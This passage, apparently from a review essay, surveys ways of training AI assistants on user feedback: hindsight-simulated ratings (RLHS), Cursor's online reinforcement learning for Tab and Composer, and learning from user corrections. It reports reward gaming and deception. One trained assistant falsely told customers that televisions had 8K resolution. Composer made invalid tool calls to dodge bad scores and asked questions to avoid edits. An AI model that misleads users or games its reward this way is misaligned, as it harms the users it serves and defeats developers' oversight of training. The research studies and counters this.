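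Following a user's original preferences, as Bob's case seems to favour, can also go wrong. If Bob had been a believer from the start, a system that did this would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The same system would push him into that life and keep him there. Education and therapy are valuable partly because they change what people want, and the numbers in Bob's example would be the same if the influence were one he later had good reason to welcome.

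The paper examines eight readings and finds that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious reading allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system, and in Bob's case the only action that meets this test is doing nothing.

The length of time over which a system maximises its reward also matters. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Longer-term feedback would reveal some harms that a quick rating misses, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait. But it would also increase the reward for some kinds of influence. Under the second reading, a system that converts Bob loses 100 points at once and regains them after two steps, so only a system that looks at least three steps ahead gains by it.

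### Rating after the consequences

One response to these problems is to keep human ratings but change when people give them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice on the spot is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, which the assistant can influence. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the screen resolution they need and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks the chance that it does is 50% expects a value of 0, and one who thinks it is 90% expects 0.8. An assistant that exaggerates this chance therefore improves its rating, even if the television lacks the resolution and is worth −1.

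In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user decides to do after the conversation and what happens as a result, such as the customer finding out whether the television meets their requirement. The rater judges the assistant only after this simulation. The simulated outcome does not depend on how the assistant described the product, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because its errors are unrelated to what the assistant said.

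They tested this with assistants that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true benefit was

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that did not meet their requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid

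The measure of true benefit gave 0.8 to a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400. A large Llama model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer had asked for. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true benefit rose together.

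In the study with people, 200 participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two assistants and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
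| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings before the outcome are almost the same, so an A/B test based on immediate reactions, like OpenAI's, would have shown little difference between an assistant that misled its customers and one that served them well.

The study is good evidence that training on simulated hindsight can help real people, but its setting suits the method. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to check, and the researchers fixed the participants' requirements. Hindsight corrects false beliefs about an outcome, but it doesn't determine which Bob should judge that outcome, since the converted Bob would also be pleased in hindsight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long and complicated consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. Simulating the consequences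 of bad therapy over several years would be much harder than checking a product's features.

### Code that users keep

Some developers can observe real consequences soon enough to train on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of doing so. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

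0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is easy to simulate but a model of the person directing the agent always introduces errors, so they train on real users. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits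 remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this when the share of replies with edits fell sharply, and changed the reward.

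Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch than a simulation does, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. This argument is convincing for an agent that stops editing, but less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users seemed to like, or for faults users can't see, such as a security flaw in code they keep. Whether an edit survives is still a better signal than an immediate rating, because it partly depends on what happened when people used the code.

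### Learning from corrections

A dissatisfied follow-up message counts against Composer, but it often also explains what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such explanations for training. They had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, and 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share of messages asking for another attempt with feedback was 83%.

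In one version of their method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the correction and rewrites its previous answer, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. In the other, a language model summarises each user's tastes from their earlier conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to pick the best and worst of 64 answers. The table shows how often a language model judge, imitating the user, preferred each trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones.

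| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's correction | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the correction | 52.0% |
| Answers picked by a general reward model | 47.9% |
| Answers picked with the summary of the user's tastes | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement did not require the users' feedback. Rewriting answers without it raised the result by 13.8 points, and using it added another 5.7. In a study, ten people preferred the two main versions to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they did not compare the main versions with those made without the feedback.

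The corrections also needed heavy filtering because some users gave harmful or inconsistent feedback. The researchers used a reward model to discard every rewrite that scored below the original, and a further filter to remove low-quality examples. Training gained 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 without it. Some corrections also did not match the answers they were paired with, because users had been responding to ChatGPT and the researchers had replaced its replies with new ones from Llama.

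A correction is harder to exploit than a thumbs-up because it specifies a change that someone else can check. The summary of a user's tastes is riskier because it rewards the assistant for giving each person the kind of answer they have liked before. Williams and colleagues' assistant used the same sort of information to find the people it could exploit.

Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of conversations and expect larger gains from an assistant that keeps learning in use. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied a difficulty with that plan. A user gives an agent a task, comments on the result once and moves on. A single attempt shows the agent how well it did, but not what would have worked better. Their method creates the missing comparisons:

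1. The agent does the task, and the user gives a score and a comment.
2. When the computer is free, the agent makes seven more attempts in private copies of the original files.
3. A frozen copy of the original model writes a scoring guide from the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, and scores the seven attempts with it.
4. Training favours the attempts that scored above the average of the seven.

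The comparison with the average matters because the model tends to score its own attempts too generously. If it adds the same amount to all seven scores, the differences between them stay the same. The table shows scores on new tasks for a small Gemma model after it had worked through 1,800 research tasks or 2,000 office tasks.

| Training | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 40.2 |
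| The single attempt and its score | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Seven extra attempts | 41.2 | 46.8 |

In a shorter test on the research tasks, Tan and colleagues made as much as 80% of the feedback misleading, and the agent still did better than both an untrained version and one whose scoring guide used only the task description. With so much of the feedback wrong, the advantage over the second version probably came from the first attempt, which the trained agent's guide also took into account. The experiment fixed the rate of misleading feedback, so it did not capture how an agent that learns to please its user would cause more of it over time. The user was another language model with a fixed list of requirements, and Tan and colleagues leave a trial with people to future work.
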